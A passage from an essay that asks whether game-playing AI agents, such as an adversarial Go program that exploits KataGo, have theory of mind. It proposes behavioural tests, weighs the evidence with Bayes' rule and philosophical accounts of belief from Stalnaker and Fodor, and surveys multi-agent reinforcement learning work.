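The bucket test needs a game in which a player can fail to see something, which rules out ordinary Go, but a simple grid world would do. Suppose agents can put on red goggles, which hide the other half of the grid, or blue goggles, which hide nothing. During training, the agent wears both kinds and its opponents wear neither. Researchers then freeze the agent's weights and put goggles on an opponent. If the agent sneaks past opponents in red goggles and avoids those in blue, it has applied something it learned from wearing the goggles itself. Each color would have to look the same to the agent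 whether the agent or its opponent wore it, since a network can't interpret an input it has never received.

The test suits game agents better than chimpanzees because it works only if the subject has never seen others behave in connection with the cue. Nobody can be sure of that with an animal that has spent years around people, but researchers control every game an agent trains on.

*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a similar test with humanoid robots. One group learned from experience that a blindfold was opaque, while another learned that an identical-looking one was transparent. The researchers had given the robots a model with parts named after brain regions, so the experiment shows that machines can take the test, but not that a theory of mind would develop in a machine without such a model.

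### What a win is worth as evidence

Game agents would be valuable evidence for the claim that theory of mind emerges in AI systems with very different designs. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes what people think. A Go adversary's network isn't a transformer, and it isn't trained on text, so if it had developed a model of beliefs, it could not have copied it from us.

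Its wins are poor evidence that it has. Write $B$ for the hypothesis that an adversary has a belief model and $W$ for the fact that it wins by manipulation. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid W)}{P(\neg B \mid W)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)} \times \frac{P(W \mid B)}{P(W \mid \neg B)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of $B$ starts at 10%, and that training produces a winning attack 95% of the time with a belief model and 80% of the time without one. The last fraction is then 95/80, or about 1.19, and the probability of $B$ rises to about 12%. The 80% is a guess, but it can't be very low, because trial and error was enough for the humanoid blocker and a search that only forecasts moves can find a trap.

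Halina's *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* defends the animal experiments against the sceptics, and its argument helps show why the Go results are weaker evidence. She holds that data support a hypothesis only if the test would probably have revealed an error if the hypothesis were false. For example, if a runner weighs the same before and after a marathon on a scale that detects only changes of a kilogram or more, that is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms, but no evidence about half a kilogram. She argues that experiments could have refuted the mindreading hypothesis many times and didn't, while the sceptics' alternative was never open to refutation because they can find a behavioural rule to fit any result.

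A sceptic could say that an animal following the right rules would have passed the same experiments. Halina thinks it unlikely that animals would happen to have the right rules, and asks for independent evidence that they use them. We have that evidence for the Go adversary, because its programmers wrote the search that predicts KataGo's moves. Its win rate is also poor evidence of theory of mind, since it would have been much the same if the adversary had no belief model.

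Most recent work on theory of mind in game agents builds the ability into the agents. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, observe that most multi-agent reinforcement learning treats other agents as part of the environment, much as the attack on a frozen victim does. They propose agents that infer their teammates' goals. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, give each agent separate representations of its own beliefs and of others' beliefs, and the agent infers others' beliefs from their behaviour. These agents collided less and duplicated less work than agents without theory of mind.

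*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a cook's intentions in *Overcooked*, such as picking up an onion. The intentions come from a fixed list, and the network is given the correct labels. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a design that would predict teammates along with the physical world, but has not tested it. In all four cases, people decided that the agent should model others. But the results of Pitliya and colleagues show that such a model can help an agent, which makes it a little more plausible that training for reward alone could produce one.

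Stronger evidence would come from an agent trained only to win a game with hidden information, with no labels for anyone's beliefs, against opponents that differed in what they had seen. After training, it would face two new opponents that had behaved identically so far, one of which had missed an important event. The agent would have observed the event. The apes in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) were in a similar position, and they looked towards the place where a person wrongly thought an object was. If the agent treated the two opponents differently on the first try, and if altering its internal record of what an opponent had seen changed its move, a rule learned from past behaviour would be a much less convincing explanation. To support the claim about different designs, the result would also have to appear in networks with little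 in common.

### Is steering behaviour all there is to theory of mind?

One could reject the distinction. Nobody has directly observed a belief, whether in a chimpanzee or a person. We attribute beliefs to people because doing so helps us predict and influence what they do. If the adversary predicts and influences KataGo better than any human can, it seems unfair to require more of it than we require of each other.

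In an appendix, Park and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The adversary aims to win, and it acts in ways that win if KataGo thinks its ring is safe. On this account, the adversary seems to believe that KataGo thinks its ring is safe, and hence to have at least a little theory of mind.

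But the same behaviour fits equally well with a claim about moves, that KataGo will not defend its ring. To choose between the two, we need situations where they lead to different actions, such as an opponent that ignores its ring because it is planning a bigger capture elsewhere. Someone who holds Stalnaker's view can accept such tests, because a disposition includes what an agent would do in cases that haven't come up. The evidence so far is discouraging for theory of mind, since the original cyclic adversary found no other plan against a version of KataGo that had learned to defend rings.

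Park and colleagues also mention a common reason for accepting that something has beliefs, that we can't explain its behaviour without them. But we can explain the adversary's behaviour using only KataGo's move probabilities and the adversary's chance of winning after each reply.

Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, require more than dispositions. Fodor held that a system must have internal states that are about something, can be true or false, and cause its behaviour. An agent that passed a wide range of behavioural tests would meet Stalnaker's standard but might not meet Fodor's. The difference would hardly matter to an opponent, but it would matter a good deal to a researcher who wanted to find the belief model in the network and switch it off.
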